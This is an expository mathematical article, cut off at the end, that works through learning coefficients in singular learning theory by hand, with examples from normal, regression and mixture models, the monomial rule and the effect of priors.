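# Learning coefficients worked out by hand: the toy models that teach singular learning theory and test its estimators

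## What the learning coefficient measures

The learning coefficient $\lambda$ measures how complex a parametric model is relative to the process that generated the data. It describes how fast the volume of nearly correct parameters shrinks as the required accuracy rises, and it determines the complexity penalty when Bayesian methods compare models by the probability they assign to the data. For classical models such as linear regression, $\lambda$ is half the number of parameters. For neural networks, mixture models and many other models with hidden structure, it can be much smaller.

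The statistician Sumio Watanabe introduced the learning coefficient in 2001 and set out the full theory, singular learning theory, in his 2009 book *Algebraic Geometry and Statistical Learning Theory*. In *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, Watanabe (2012) explains that a quantity from algebraic geometry replaces half the parameter count in the standard formula for comparing models.

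### Model, truth and prior

The definition uses a model, a truth and a prior. The model is a family of probability distributions $p(x|w)$ whose parameter $w$ ranges over a compact set $W$ in $d$-dimensional space. The truth is the distribution $q(x)$ from which the samples $X_1, \dots, X_n$ are drawn independently. The prior $\varphi(w)$ is a density on $W$ that expresses which parameters seemed plausible before any data arrived.

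The Kullback-Leibler divergence compares the truth with the model at $w$:

$$K(w) = \int q(x) \log \frac{q(x)}{p(x|w)}\, dx .$$

$K(w)$ is never negative, and it is zero exactly when the model at $w$ equals the true distribution. Such values of $w$ are called true parameters. Toy models have at least one because their designers choose the true distribution from within the model.

A model is regular if different parameters always give different distributions (the model is identifiable) and its Fisher information matrix is invertible everywhere. The entries of that matrix are the averages, under $p(x|w)$, of the products of pairs of partial derivatives of $\log p(x|w)$ with respect to the parameters. At a true parameter, the matrix equals the matrix of second derivatives of $K$. Any other model is singular. In his book, Watanabe counts regular models as singular too and calls the non-regular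 ones "strictly singular".

Furman's *Singular learning theory*, a set of nineteen exercises for learners, opens with the plainest regular model there is, a normal distribution with variance 1 and unknown mean $w$. Let the true mean be $w_0$. Then

$$\log \frac{q(x)}{p(x|w)} = \tfrac12 (x-w)^2 - \tfrac12 (x-w_0)^2 .$$

Under the truth the first square averages $1 + (w-w_0)^2$ and the second averages 1, so $K(w) = \tfrac12 (w-w_0)^2$. The derivative of $\log p(x|w)$ is $x - w$, whose mean square is 1, so the Fisher information is 1 at every $w$. The only true parameter is $w_0$, and $K$ is a parabola around it.

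### The free energy, and why regular models give d/2

The free energy is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model and prior together give to the data:

$$F_n = -\log \int_W \prod_{i=1}^n p(X_i|w)\, \varphi(w)\, dw .$$

Lower is better. Write $L_n(w) = -\frac1n \sum_i \log p(X_i|w)$ for the average loss on the sample. Watanabe's central theorem, under technical conditions on the model, is that for a true parameter $w_0$

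$$F_n = nL_n(w_0) + \lambda \log n - (m-1)\log\log n + O_p(1),$$

where $m$ is a positive integer, the multiplicity, and $O_p(1)$ stands for a random remainder that stays bounded in probability as $n$ grows. The first term is the same for every model that contains the truth, so between two such models the contest comes down to $\lambda$. If their coefficients differ by 1/3 and both have $m = 1$, then at a million samples the one with the smaller coefficient gives the data a probability about $10^{6/3} = 100$ times higher, up to a constant factor.

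For the normal model the whole calculation fits in a few lines. Take a flat prior of density 1 on the line. With $\bar X$ for the sample mean, $\sum (X_i - w)^2 = \sum (X_i - \bar X)^2 + n(w-\bar X)^2$, and the integral over $w$ is a Gaussian integral equal to $\sqrt{2\pi/n}$. Therefore

$$F_n = nL_n(\bar X) + \tfrac12 \log n - \tfrac12 \log 2\pi .$$

Replacing $\bar X$ by $w_0$ in the first term changes it by $\frac n2 (\bar X - w_0)^2$. This change is half the square of a standard normal variable for every $n$, so it belongs to the remainder. The other terms give $\lambda = 1/2$ and $m = 1$, with $d = 1$.

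The same thing happens in $d$ dimensions. Near its only true parameter a regular model has $K(w) \approx \frac12 (w-w_0)^\top H (w-w_0)$ with $H$ the Fisher information matrix, and

$$\int e^{-nK(w)} \varphi(w)\, dw \;\approx\; \varphi(w_0)\, \frac{(2\pi)^{d/2}}{\sqrt{\det H}}\; n^{-d/2} .$$

Each direction contributes a factor $n^{-1/2}$, because the parameters that still fit the data fill an interval of about that width. The negative logarithm of the product of these $d$ factors is $\frac d2 \log n$, the penalty in the Bayesian information criterion, which statisticians have used since 1978. Carroll, in *DSLT 1. The RLCT Measures the Effective Dimension of Neural Networks*, goes through this derivation and shows that it fails when $H$ is not invertible, because the determinant is then zero and the right-hand side is meaningless.

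### Three definitions that agree

The free energy expansion is one way to define the pair $(\lambda, m)$. There are two others, and for calculation they are usually more convenient. One is a volume law. Let $V(\varepsilon)$ be the prior volume of the parameters with $K(w) < \varepsilon$; then as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero,

$$V(\varepsilon) \approx c\, \varepsilon^{\lambda} (\log 1/\varepsilon)^{m-1} .$$

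The other uses the zeta function $\zeta(z) = \int_W K(w)^z \varphi(w)\, dw$. The integral converges when the real part of $z$ is positive, and the function it defines extends analytically to the whole complex plane except for poles at negative rational numbers. The largest pole is $-\lambda$, and its order is $m$.

All three are easy to check on $K(w) = w^2$ with $w$ between $-1$ and $1$ and $\varphi = 1$. (This prior has total mass 2, which affects only constants.)

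- Volume: $w^2 < \varepsilon$ means $|w| < \sqrt\varepsilon$, so $V(\varepsilon) = 2\varepsilon^{1/2}$. The exponent is 1/2 and there is no logarithm.
- Zeta function: $\zeta(z) = 2\int_0^1 w^{2z}\, dw = \frac{2}{2z+1}$, which has a single pole, at $z = -1/2$, of order 1.
- Free energy, with $nK$ in place of the sample loss: $\int_{-1}^1 e^{-nw^2}\, dw \approx \sqrt{\pi/n}$, and minus its logarithm is $\frac12 \log n$ plus a constant.

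Each gives $\lambda = 1/2$ and $m = 1$. The agreement is no accident of the example. Lin (2010), in *Ideal-Theoretic Strategies for Asymptotic Approximation of Marginal Likelihood Integrals*, explains it through the derivative of the volume, $v(t) = V'(t)$, which records how much prior mass sits at each level of $K$. Both integrals depend on the model only through $v$:

$$\zeta(z) = \int t^z\, v(t)\, dt, \qquad \int_W e^{-nK}\varphi\, dw = \int e^{-nt}\, v(t)\, dt .$$

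Suppose $v(t) = t^{\lambda-1}(\log 1/t)^{m-1}$ for $t$ between 0 and 1. Integrating $v$ from 0 to $\varepsilon$ gives the volume law. The zeta function $\int_0^1 t^z v(t)\,dt$ equals $(m-1)!/(z+\lambda)^m$, which has a pole of order $m$ at $-\lambda$. The partition function $\int_0^1 e^{-nt} v(t)\,dt$ behaves like a constant times $n^{-\lambda}(\log n)^{m-1}$. Taking minus its logarithm gives the free energy, where the $\log\log n$ term has a minus sign because a higher multiplicity means more volume and so a lower free energy. Lin defines the zeta function with $K^{-z}$, takes its smallest positive pole, and writes $\theta$ for $m$, but the resulting pair is the same.

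This argument falls short of the theorem because the actual free energy contains the sample loss, whereas $K$ is the expected loss minus its value at $w_0$. Most of the integral comes from parameters where $nK$ is of order 1, and there the random fluctuations are of the same order as $nK$. These fluctuations could be computed directly in the normal model, but controlling them in singular models is the hard part of Watanabe's proof. The toy calculations rely on that part of the proof without reproducing it.

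The volume law also gives the most direct interpretation of $\lambda$. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, count the bits needed to pick out the parameter settings with $K < \varepsilon$. When $m = 1$, halving $\varepsilon$ multiplies the volume by $2^{-\lambda}$, so picking out the smaller set takes $\lambda$ more bits. For a regular model, this is half a bit per parameter.

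### The coefficient depends on the truth

Furman's second exercise makes the normal model singular by writing its mean as $w^3$. Every real number is the cube of exactly one real number, so the model contains the same distributions as before. However, $K(w) = \frac12 (w^3 - w_0^3)^2$, and the Fisher information is $9w^4$, which vanishes at $w = 0$. If the true mean is zero, then $K = \frac12 w^6$, so $K < \varepsilon$ when $|w| < (2\varepsilon)^{1/6}$, and $\lambda = 1/6$. For any other true mean, $K$ is quadratic near $w_0$ to leading order, and $\lambda = 1/2$. So $\lambda$ depends on how the parameters map to distributions near the true one, not just on which distributions the model can express. A smooth change of coordinates with a smooth inverse changes volumes only by bounded factors, so it preserves $\lambda$. Cubing can change $\lambda$ because its inverse, the cube root, has infinite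 slope at zero.

*A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* (Graziani, 2026) gives a two-parameter example, a network with one hidden unit that computes $b(ax)^r$, with $r \ge 2$ and Gaussian noise on the output. Up to a constant, $K$ is $(ba^r - u_0)^2$, where $u_0$ is the true coefficient of $x^r$. If $u_0 \neq 0$, the true parameters form curves, the set $K < \varepsilon$ is a strip of width about $\sqrt\varepsilon$ along them, and $\lambda = 1/2$, which is half of $d/2 = 1$. If $u_0 = 0$, then $K = a^{2r}b^2$, and the rule for monomials gives $\lambda = 1/(2r)$.

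The rank $r$ of the Fisher information bounds the learning coefficient but does not generally determine it. Replacing $d$ with $r$ in the regular formula gives the right answer when the remaining parameters have no effect on the distribution, but in the cubic model at zero it gives $\lambda = 0$, which is wrong. Each of the $r$ directions in which $K$ curves adds 1/2 to the exponent. In the other $d - r$ directions $K$ has no second-order term, and since it cannot be negative it has no third-order term along them either, so each adds at most 1/4. For a true parameter in the interior of $W$, where $K$ is comparable to a sum of squares, the coefficient near that parameter therefore lies between $r/2$ and $(d+r)/4$, which are equal only when $r = d$. Furman sets the lower bound as an exercise marked hard, and Graziani takes the upper bound from Lin.

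### Local coefficients

A singular model can have many true parameters, and $K$ need not look the same at all of them. The local learning coefficient at a point is the coefficient that results from restricting the parameters to a small neighbourhood of that point. Take a normal model with mean $w^2(w-1)$ and a true mean of zero. The true parameters are $w = 0$ and $w = 1$, and

$$K(w) = \tfrac12\, w^4 (w-1)^2 .$$

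Near 0, the factor $(w-1)^2$ is close to 1, so the set $K < \varepsilon$ is roughly $|w| < (2\varepsilon)^{1/4}$ and the local coefficient is 1/4. Near 1, the factor $w^4$ is close to 1 and the local coefficient is 1/2. With a flat prior of density 1, the total volume is about $2(2\varepsilon)^{1/4} + 2(2\varepsilon)^{1/2}$. At $\varepsilon = 10^{-8}$, the first term is 0.024 and the second is 0.0003. Their ratio grows as $\varepsilon$ falls, so the first term determines the global coefficient, which is 1/4.

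In general, the global coefficient is the minimum of the local coefficients over the true parameters. Lin proves this by covering the compact set $W$ with finitely many small neighbourhoods and adding up their zeta functions. The leading pole of the sum comes from the neighbourhood with the smallest coefficient. If several points tie for the minimum, the global multiplicity is the largest of theirs. With enough data, Bayesian learning therefore favours the most degenerate true parameter.

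Lau and colleagues extend the local definition to a local minimum $w^*$ of the loss that may not be a true parameter, by replacing $K(w)$ with $K(w) - K(w^*)$. In practice, people try to estimate the local version because training a network produces one parameter rather than a posterior over all of them.

### The learning coefficient and the real log canonical threshold

Many texts use "learning coefficient" and "real log canonical threshold" (RLCT) as synonyms. Strictly, the learning coefficient depends on the model, the truth and the prior. The RLCT is defined for any real analytic function, as the same exponent with that function in place of $K$ and ordinary volume in place of prior volume. The two are equal for $K$ as long as the prior is positive on the true parameters, because a density that stays between two positive constants can change $c$ in the volume law but not the exponent.

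A prior that vanishes at the truth separates them. Let $K = w^2$ on the interval from $-1$ to $1$, with prior density $\frac32 w^2$. The prior volume of $K < \varepsilon$ is $\int_{-\sqrt\varepsilon}^{\sqrt\varepsilon} \frac32 w^2\, dw = \varepsilon^{3/2}$, so the learning coefficient is 3/2. The RLCT of $w^2$ is still 1/2. (Lin's notation allows for this by listing the prior as a second argument of the threshold.)

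The learning coefficient is defined relative to a model, so a small $\lambda$ does not mean that a function is simple in any absolute sense. Lau and colleagues show this with a contrived regression model, $w^8 f_1(x) + (1-w^8) f_2(x)$ with $w$ between 0 and 1, where $f_1$ is the identity and $f_2$ is a random lookup table. When the true function is the identity, $\lambda = 1/2$, but when it is the lookup table, $K$ grows like $w^{16}$ and $\lambda$ is only $1/16$. They conjecture that realistic networks are less pathological.

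### Why exact values are rare

In the examples so far, $K$ was close to a power of one variable or could be brought to that form by eye, but usually this isn't possible. Hironaka's 1964 theorem on resolution of singularities guarantees that some change of variables locally turns any analytic $K$ into a monomial. Finding that change is laborious, though, and Lin reports that the statistical problems of interest were too big for the available software. The calculation also has to be redone for each kind of true distribution, because $\lambda$ depends on it.

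Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara (2026), in *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models*, say exact values exist for mixture models, three-layer perceptrons, restricted Boltzmann machines, Bayesian networks, deep linear networks and factor analysis. This is slightly overstated, since the 2003 paper they cite for mixture models has "upper bounds" in its title. Lau and colleagues more carefully describe this literature as bounding or computing the coefficient. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues contribute an algorithm, the first of its kind as far as they know, that returns the exact local value at a point for any polynomial $K$ in two parameters. Neural networks usually have far more parameters, but two are enough for many of the examples that learners meet.

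Most of those examples come from four places. Watanabe's 2009 book introduced the theory and several standard calculations. Carroll's series of posts, "Distilling Singular Learning Theory", explains the book to newcomers, starting from the volume law. Furman wrote his exercises for people who have already read something like Carroll's posts. In *Notes on flatness and the real log canonical threshold*, Ganev works with the reciprocal of the threshold, which he calls flatness, so $x^k$ has flatness $k$ at the origin. He computes it for functions such as $x^2 + y^2$ and the cuspidal cubic $y^2 + x^3$.

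## When the divergence is a monomial

The learning coefficient is easiest to find when $K$ is a power of one parameter or a product of such powers. In the cubic normal model, the smallest singular case, the mean is $w^3$, and $\lambda$ is 1/6 when the true mean is zero and 1/2 otherwise. The volume argument used for that model gives $\lambda$ for every one-parameter model. Ganev points out that near a zero, any analytic function of one variable is a power times a nonvanishing factor. Since $K$ is never negative, the power is even. If $K$ behaves like $(w-w_0)^{2k}$, then $K < \varepsilon$ on an interval of width proportional to $\varepsilon^{1/(2k)}$, so $\lambda = 1/(2k)$.

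The jump from 1/6 to 1/2 looks abrupt, and at any finite accuracy it isn't. One of the exercises in Furman's *Singular learning theory* is to fix a small $\varepsilon$ and plot the volume against the true parameter. With a flat prior of density 1, $w_0 > 0$ and $s = \sqrt{2\varepsilon}$, the condition $K < \varepsilon$ puts $w^3$ within $s$ of $w_0^3$, so

$$V(\varepsilon) = \sqrt[3]{w_0^3 + s} - \sqrt[3]{w_0^3 - s} .$$

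$V$ is about $2s^{1/3}$, proportional to $\varepsilon^{1/6}$, when $s$ is much larger than $w_0^3$, and about $2s/(3w_0^2)$, proportional to $\varepsilon^{1/2}$, when $s$ is much smaller. For $w_0 = 0.1$ the changeover comes at $\varepsilon = 5 \times 10^{-7}$. The slope of $\log V$ against $\log \varepsilon$ is 0.168 at $\varepsilon = 5 \times 10^{-5}$ and 0.502 at $5 \times 10^{-9}$. A posterior based on $n$ samples depends on parameters where $K$ is of order $1/n$. With far fewer than two million samples, this model therefore behaves as if the true mean were zero, because the actual value, 0.001, is hard to distinguish from zero with so little data.

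The coefficient also determines how accurately the model predicts. *Learning Coefficients in Semi-Regular Models* (Kurumadani, 2024) gives the average loss of Bayesian prediction on a new data point as the entropy of the truth plus $\lambda/n$, with a correction of $-(m-1)/(n\log n)$. This follows from the free energy, because the average loss on the next point is the average increase in free energy from $n$ samples to $n+1$, and $\lambda\log(n+1) - \lambda\log n$ is about $\lambda/n$. When the true mean is zero, not knowing it adds an average of $1/(6n)$ to the cubic model's loss, a third of what it adds to the ordinary normal model's.

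### A product of two parameters

Take the regression model $y = abx + \text{noise}$, with standard normal noise and a true slope of zero. The model's prediction is off by $abx$, so

$$K(a,b) = \tfrac12\, \mathbb{E}[x^2]\; a^2 b^2 .$$

The constant in front only rescales $\varepsilon$, so we can drop it. The true parameters are the two axes $a = 0$ and $b = 0$, which cross at the origin, where every second derivative of $K$ is zero.

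On the unit square with a flat prior, the volume is the area where $a^2b^2 \le \varepsilon$, that is, where $ab \le s$ with $s = \sqrt\varepsilon$. (This $s$ differs from the one above by a factor of $\sqrt2$.) If $a \le s$, every $b$ between 0 and 1 qualifies, and this strip has area $s$. If $a$ is larger, $b$ can go up to $s/a$. Therefore

$$V(\varepsilon) = s + \int_s^1 \frac{s}{a}\, da = s\,(1 + \log 1/s) = \sqrt\varepsilon\,\bigl(1 + \tfrac12 \log 1/\varepsilon\bigr).$$

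The power is 1/2 and the logarithm appears once, so $\lambda = 1/2$ and $m = 2$. The square from $-1$ to $1$ is made of four copies of this one, so it has the same $\lambda$ and $m$.

The logarithm arises because each halving of $a$ adds the same area to the integral. Values of $a$ between 1/2 and 1 contribute $s\log 2$. Those between 1/4 and 1/2 contribute the same amount, because the strip is twice as high and half as wide, and this continues down to $a = s$. At $\varepsilon = 10^{-8}$ the total area is 0.00102, about ten times $\sqrt\varepsilon$, and the slope of $\log V$ against $\log\varepsilon$ is still only 0.45, below its limit of 1/2, which makes numerical checks harder.

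Now let the true slope be $c$, somewhere between 0 and 1. The divergence is proportional to $(ab-c)^2$, and no new integral is necessary. Write $A(t) = t(1+\log 1/t)$ for the area where $ab \le t$. Its derivative is $\log 1/t$, so the area where $ab$ lies within $s$ of $c$ is

$$A(c+s) - A(c-s) \approx 2\sqrt\varepsilon\, \log(1/c) .$$

This gives $\lambda = 1/2$ and $m = 1$. The true parameters now form one smooth arc of a hyperbola with no crossing. The factor $\log(1/c)$ is 4.6 at $c = 0.01$ and grows without limit as $c$ goes to zero. At $c = 0$, the factor that depends on $\varepsilon$ replaces it.

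Unlike in the cubic model, $\lambda$ is the same here for every true slope, and only the multiplicity $m$ changes. (When $a$ and $b$ are matrices, $\lambda$ itself depends on the rank of the true product.) The effect of $m$ on the free energy is modest. At a million samples, $\log\log n$ is 2.6, so raising $m$ from 1 to 2 increases the probability of the data by a factor of $\log n \approx 14$, up to a constant. A difference of 1/2 in $\lambda$ would change it by a factor of 1000.

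### The rule for any monomial

The zeta function gives the general case in one line. Let

$$K(w) = w_1^{2k_1} \cdots w_d^{2k_d}$$

on the cube where each $w_j$ runs from 0 to 1, and let the density in the integral be a constant times $w_1^{h_1}\cdots w_d^{h_d}$. Everything factors, so up to that constant

$$\zeta(z) = \prod_{j=1}^d \int_0^1 w_j^{2k_j z + h_j}\, dw_j = \prod_{j=1}^d \frac{1}{2k_j z + h_j + 1} .$$

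The $j$-th factor has a pole at $z = -(h_j+1)/(2k_j)$. The largest pole is the one closest to zero, so

$$\lambda = \min_j \frac{h_j + 1}{2k_j}, \qquad m = \text{the number of } j \text{ that attain the minimum.}$$

A parameter with $k_j = 0$ contributes no pole, and its ratio counts as infinite. *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics* (Watanabe, 2022) states the rule in this form. The exponents $h_j$ can come from the prior, the Jacobian of a change of variables, or both, since the two multiply in the integral. Kurumadani writes the exponents of $K$ as $k_j$ rather than $2k_j$, so his formula has no 2 in the denominator. Anyone combining formulas from different papers first has to check which convention each one uses.

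In practice, a divergence is typically a monomial times a positive factor that stays between two positive constants near the point of interest. Watanabe gives a comparison rule for this case. If $K_1 \le cK_2$ for a positive constant $c$, and both have the same prior, then the coefficient of $K_1$ is at most that of $K_2$. Applying the rule in both directions shows that the factor does not change $\lambda$. It does not change $m$ either, because the volume for $K$ lies between the monomial's volumes at two constant multiples of $\varepsilon$.

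A probabilistic argument also shows why the minimum appears, and it gives exact volumes. If each $w_j$ is drawn independently with density $(h_j+1)w_j^{h_j}$ on the interval from 0 to 1, then $-\log w_j$ has an exponential distribution with rate $h_j+1$, and $-2k_j \log w_j$ has one with rate $\lambda_j = (h_j+1)/(2k_j)$. These variables sum to $-\log K$, so the volume $V(\varepsilon)$ is the probability that the sum exceeds $T = \log(1/\varepsilon)$. For large $T$, the variable with the smallest rate, $\lambda$, has the heaviest tail and determines the exponential decay $e^{-\lambda T} = \varepsilon^\lambda$. If $m$ variables share the smallest rate, the tail gains a factor of $T^{m-1}$ because a large total can be split among them in more ways. With two rates of 1/2, the probability is $e^{-T/2}(1+T/2)$, which is the area already found for $a^2b^2$.

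Applied to $K = a^2b^4$, the rule compares 1/2 for $a$ with 1/4 for $b$. So $\lambda = 1/4$ and $m = 1$. Up to a constant, this is the divergence of the regression $y = ab^2x + \text{noise}$ when the true slope is zero, which is the case $r = 2$ of the network from Graziani with the letters exchanged. A direct integral confirms the result. The condition is $ab^2 \le s$. All $a$ qualify when $b \le \sqrt s$, and otherwise $a$ can go up to $s/b^2$, so

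$$V(\varepsilon) = \sqrt s + \int_{\sqrt s}^1 \frac{s}{b^2}\, db = 2\sqrt s - s = 2\varepsilon^{1/4} - \varepsilon^{1/2} .$$

Suppose $K_1$ and $K_2$ have coefficients $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ and depend on separate parameters with separate priors. Then $K_1K_2$ has coefficient $\min(\lambda_1, \lambda_2)$, and $K_1 + K_2$ has coefficient $\lambda_1 + \lambda_2$. Watanabe lists both facts. The rule for sums holds because the integral of $e^{-n(K_1+K_2)}$ factors into two integrals that decay like $n^{-\lambda_1}$ and $n^{-\lambda_2}$, apart from logarithms. For example, $a^2$ and $b^2$ each have coefficient 1/2, so $a^2 + b^2$ has coefficient 1 and $a^2b^2$ has coefficient 1/2.

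### Priors that vanish at the truth

The prior $\frac32 w^2$ raised the learning coefficient of $K = w^2$ from 1/2 to 3/2, which the rule gives directly as $(2+1)/2$. With two parameters, a vanishing prior can change $\lambda$, $m$ or both. The table gives exact volumes on the unit square.

| $K$ | Prior density | Ratio for $a$ | Ratio for $b$ | $\lambda$ | $m$ | $V(\varepsilon)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
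| $a^2b^2$ | $1$ | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2 | $\sqrt\varepsilon\,(1+\frac12\log 1/\varepsilon)$ |
| $a^2b^2$ | $2a$ | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | $2\sqrt\varepsilon - \varepsilon$ |
| $a^2b^2$ | $4ab$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | $\varepsilon\,(1+\log 1/\varepsilon)$ |
| $a^2b^4$ | $1$ | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1 | $2\varepsilon^{1/4} - \varepsilon^{1/2}$ |
| $a^2b^4$ | $2b$ | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2 | $\sqrt\varepsilon\,(1+\frac12\log 1/\varepsilon)$ |

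In the second row, the prior vanishes along $a = 0$ but not along $b = 0$ away from the origin. The line $b = 0$ therefore still determines $\lambda$, and only the logarithm disappears. The last row has the same volume as the first because the substitution $u = b^2$ turns $a^2b^4$ into $a^2u^2$ and the density $2b$ into a uniform density.

According to Furman's last exercise, the coefficient stays the same so long as the prior is "supported" at the true parameter. This is true if "supported" means that the density is positive there, but false under the usual mathematical definition, since zero belongs to the support of the prior $\frac32 w^2$ and the coefficient still triples.

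Jeffreys' prior is a prior of this kind, and a standard choice for statisticians who want an answer that does not depend on the parameterisation. It is proportional to the square root of the determinant of the Fisher information matrix, so it vanishes wherever that matrix is singular. Watanabe notes that with this prior a singular model has $\lambda \ge d/2$. In the cubic model the Fisher information is $9w^4$, so Jeffreys' prior is proportional to $w^2$. At a true mean of zero the rule gives $\lambda = (2+1)/6 = 1/2$, which equals $d/2$. The singularity has no effect on $\lambda$ because this prior is a flat prior on the mean $w^3$. The product model's predictions depend only on $ab$, so the determinant is zero at every parameter and the model has no Jeffreys' prior.

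### A mixture with the same divergence

Normal mixtures look quite unlike regression, yet one of them leads to $a^2b^2$ again. Suppose the data come from a standard normal distribution $N(0,1)$, and the model is

$$(1-a)\,N(0,1) + a\,N(b,1),$$

with weight $a$ between 0 and 1 and $b$ in a bounded interval around zero. Dividing the model density by the true one gives $1 + aZ$, where $Z = e^{bX - b^2/2} - 1$. Under the truth $Z$ has mean 0 and mean square $e^{b^2}-1$. Expanding the logarithm to second order,

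$$K(a,b) = -\mathbb{E}\log(1+aZ) \approx \tfrac12 a^2\bigl(e^{b^2}-1\bigr) \approx \tfrac12 a^2b^2 .$$

The first approximation needs $aZ$ to be small and the second needs $b$ to be small, but the result requires neither. The quotient $K/(a^2b^2)$ extends continuously to the lines $a = 0$ and $b = 0$ and is positive throughout, so it stays between two positive constants on the whole bounded region. The comparison rule then gives $\lambda = 1/2$ and $m = 2$. The geometry is the same as in the regression model. The second component's position has no effect on $a = 0$, where that component is absent, and the weight has no effect on $b = 0$, where the components coincide.

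Kariya and Watanabe (2018), in *Asymptotic Analysis of the Bayesian Likelihood Ratio for Testing Homogeneity*, use this divergence to test whether data come from one normal distribution or two. (They print it with a minus sign, which must be a slip because $K$ cannot be negative.) They let the prior range of $b$ shrink with the sample size like $n^{-\alpha}$, and the coefficient of $\log n$ in the free energy, relative to the single normal, becomes $\frac12 - \alpha$. At $\alpha = 0$ their formula is $\frac12 \log n - \log\log n$, which agrees with $\lambda = 1/2$ and $m = 2$. At $\alpha = 1/2$ the dependence on $n$ disappears, leaving a random limit that they compute from the leading terms. In 10,000 simulated datasets of 50 points each, a test with a nominal error rate of 5% rejected the single normal in 5.22% of cases. This supports the monomial approximation, though with $b$ confined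 to a range of order $n^{-1/2}$.

The volume calculation covers $K$ but not the random part of the free energy, which needs separate treatment for normal mixtures. *A Bayesian information criterion for singular models* (2013) classes these mixtures as non-analytic and notes that Watanabe's result can be extended to mixtures with a known common variance by suitably bounding the log-likelihood ratios.

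The prior on the weight can change both $\lambda$ and where the posterior concentrates. A common choice is the Beta density, proportional to $a^{\beta-1}(1-a)^{\beta-1}$, the two-component version of the Dirichlet prior. The integrals behind the rule converge for any exponent above $-1$, so near $a = 0$ we can take $h = \beta - 1$, which makes the ratio for $a$ equal to $\beta/2$. The ratio for $b$ is $1/2$. If $\beta < 1$, then $\lambda = \beta/2$ and the posterior concentrates on $a = 0$, where the second component is unused. If $\beta > 1$, then $\lambda = 1/2$ with $m = 1$ and the posterior concentrates on $b = 0$, where both components are in use and coincide. The two ratios are equal at $\beta = 1$, where the behavior changes. Watanabe describes such a change, in general mixtures with a Dirichlet prior, as a phase transition.

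The learning coefficient changes when the other mean is also free. If the mixture's weight $a$ and means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are all unknown and the truth is $N(0,1)$, *Estimation of the Learning Coefficient Using Empirical Loss* (2025) gives $\lambda = 3/4$. *A Bayesian information criterion for singular models* gives the same value. When the truth is a genuine mixture of two components, it gives $\lambda = 3/2$, the regular value for three parameters.

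The monomial $a^2b^4$ explains the 3/4. Write $\mu = (1-a)\mu_1 + a\mu_2$ for the overall mean and $\delta = \mu_2 - \mu_1$ for the separation. The variance of the mixture is $1 + a(1-a)\delta^2$. When $\mu = 0$, every higher moment differs from its standard normal value by a multiple of $a(1-a)\delta^2$, so the mean and variance control the whole discrepancy, and for small means $K$ is comparable to

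$$\mu^2 + a^2(1-a)^2\delta^4 .$$

For fixed $a$, the linear change of variables from $(\mu_1,\mu_2)$ to $(\mu,\delta)$ has determinant 1, so it preserves volume. The two terms involve separate variables, so their coefficients add. The first contributes 1/2 and the second 1/4, for a total of 3/4. At true parameters with $\mu_1 = 0$, $a = 0$ and $\mu_2 \neq 0$, the separation is not zero, so the second term behaves like $a^2$ and the local coefficient is $1/2 + 1/2 = 1$, which leaves 3/4 as the minimum.

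### Two zeros of different order

Consider a normal model with mean $\sqrt2\,(w+1)(w-1)^2$, a true mean of zero and a flat prior on the interval from $-2$ to $2$. Its divergence is

$$K(w) = (w+1)^2 (w-1)^4 .$$

This is about $16(w+1)^2$ near $w = -1$ and about $4(w-1)^4$ near $w = 1$, so the local coefficients are 1/2 and 1/4, and the global one is 1/4.

Both parameters fit perfectly, so the likelihood at the two points is identical. What separates them is how much room there is around each. Replace the sample loss by its average, so that the posterior is proportional to $e^{-nK}$. The two peaks then have weights

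$$\int e^{-16nu^2}\, du \approx 0.44\, n^{-1/2} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \int e^{-4nu^4}\, du \approx 1.28\, n^{-1/4} .$$

The peak at $w = -1$ holds about 10% of the posterior at 100 samples, 3% at ten thousand and 1% at a million. With enough data, almost all of the posterior lies near $w = 1$, where the model is more degenerate. An actual sample multiplies each peak's mass by a random factor, but these factors don't systematically grow or shrink with $n$, so the ratio of the mass near $-1$ to the mass near $1$ still falls like $n^{-1/4}$.

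A prior that is positive at both points can only delay the posterior's move to $w = 1$. If its density at $-1$ is 100 times its density at 1, the two peaks balance at about 1.4 million samples, and the peak at 1 dominates beyond that. A prior proportional to $(w-1)^2$ raises the local coefficient at 1 to $(2+1)/4 = 3/4$, so the global coefficient becomes 1/2 and the posterior concentrates at $-1$. With a prior proportional to $|w-1|$, the local coefficients tie at 1/2. The multiplicity is still 1, because $m$ counts ties between parameters in one monomial, not between separate points.

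When the true parameters form lines, the same comparison applies along them. *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory* (2025) identifies the most efficient true parameter as the one with the smallest local coefficient and the largest multiplicity. For $K = a^2b^4$, every point on the line $b = 0$, including its crossing with $a = 0$, has a local coefficient of 1/4 and a multiplicity of 1, so these points tie under this criterion. The posterior spreads along the line with a density proportional to $a^{-1/2}$, so half of it lies at $a < 1/4$.

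For $K = a^2b^2$, every true parameter has a local coefficient of 1/2, but only the origin has a multiplicity of 2, and the posterior concentrates there very slowly. The small square where both $a$ and $b$ are below 0.1 covers 1% of the unit square. Rescaling the exact area shows that this small square contains 55% of the parameters with $K < 10^{-8}$ and 76% of those with $K < 10^{-16}$.

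## Changing variables until the divergence is a monomial

Few divergences are monomials in the model's original parameters. The simplest example of one that isn't is $x^2+y^2$, which is, up to a constant factor, the divergence of a two-dimensional normal model with an unknown mean and a true mean of zero. No smooth, invertible change of coordinates turns it into a monomial, because it vanishes only at the origin, whereas a monomial in two variables vanishes along at least one whole axis.

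Polar coordinates turn $x^2+y^2$ into the monomial $r^2$, and the area element becomes $r\,dr\,d\theta$. But the change of variables isn't invertible at the origin, where every angle maps to the same point. The monomial rule, with exponent 2 from $K$ and exponent 1 from the factor $r$, gives $\lambda = (1+1)/2 = 1$, which is the regular value $d/2$.

### What Hironaka's theorem provides

Hironaka's theorem guarantees a change of variables like this for every analytic $K$. Lin states it in the form that a calculation needs. Let $w_0$ be a true parameter in the interior of $W$, and let $K$ be analytic near $w_0$ and not identically zero. Then there is a $d$-dimensional space $M$, made of overlapping coordinate patches (charts), and an analytic map $g$ from $M$ onto a neighbourhood of $w_0$. Around any point of $M$ where $K(g(u)) = 0$, suitable coordinates $u$ give

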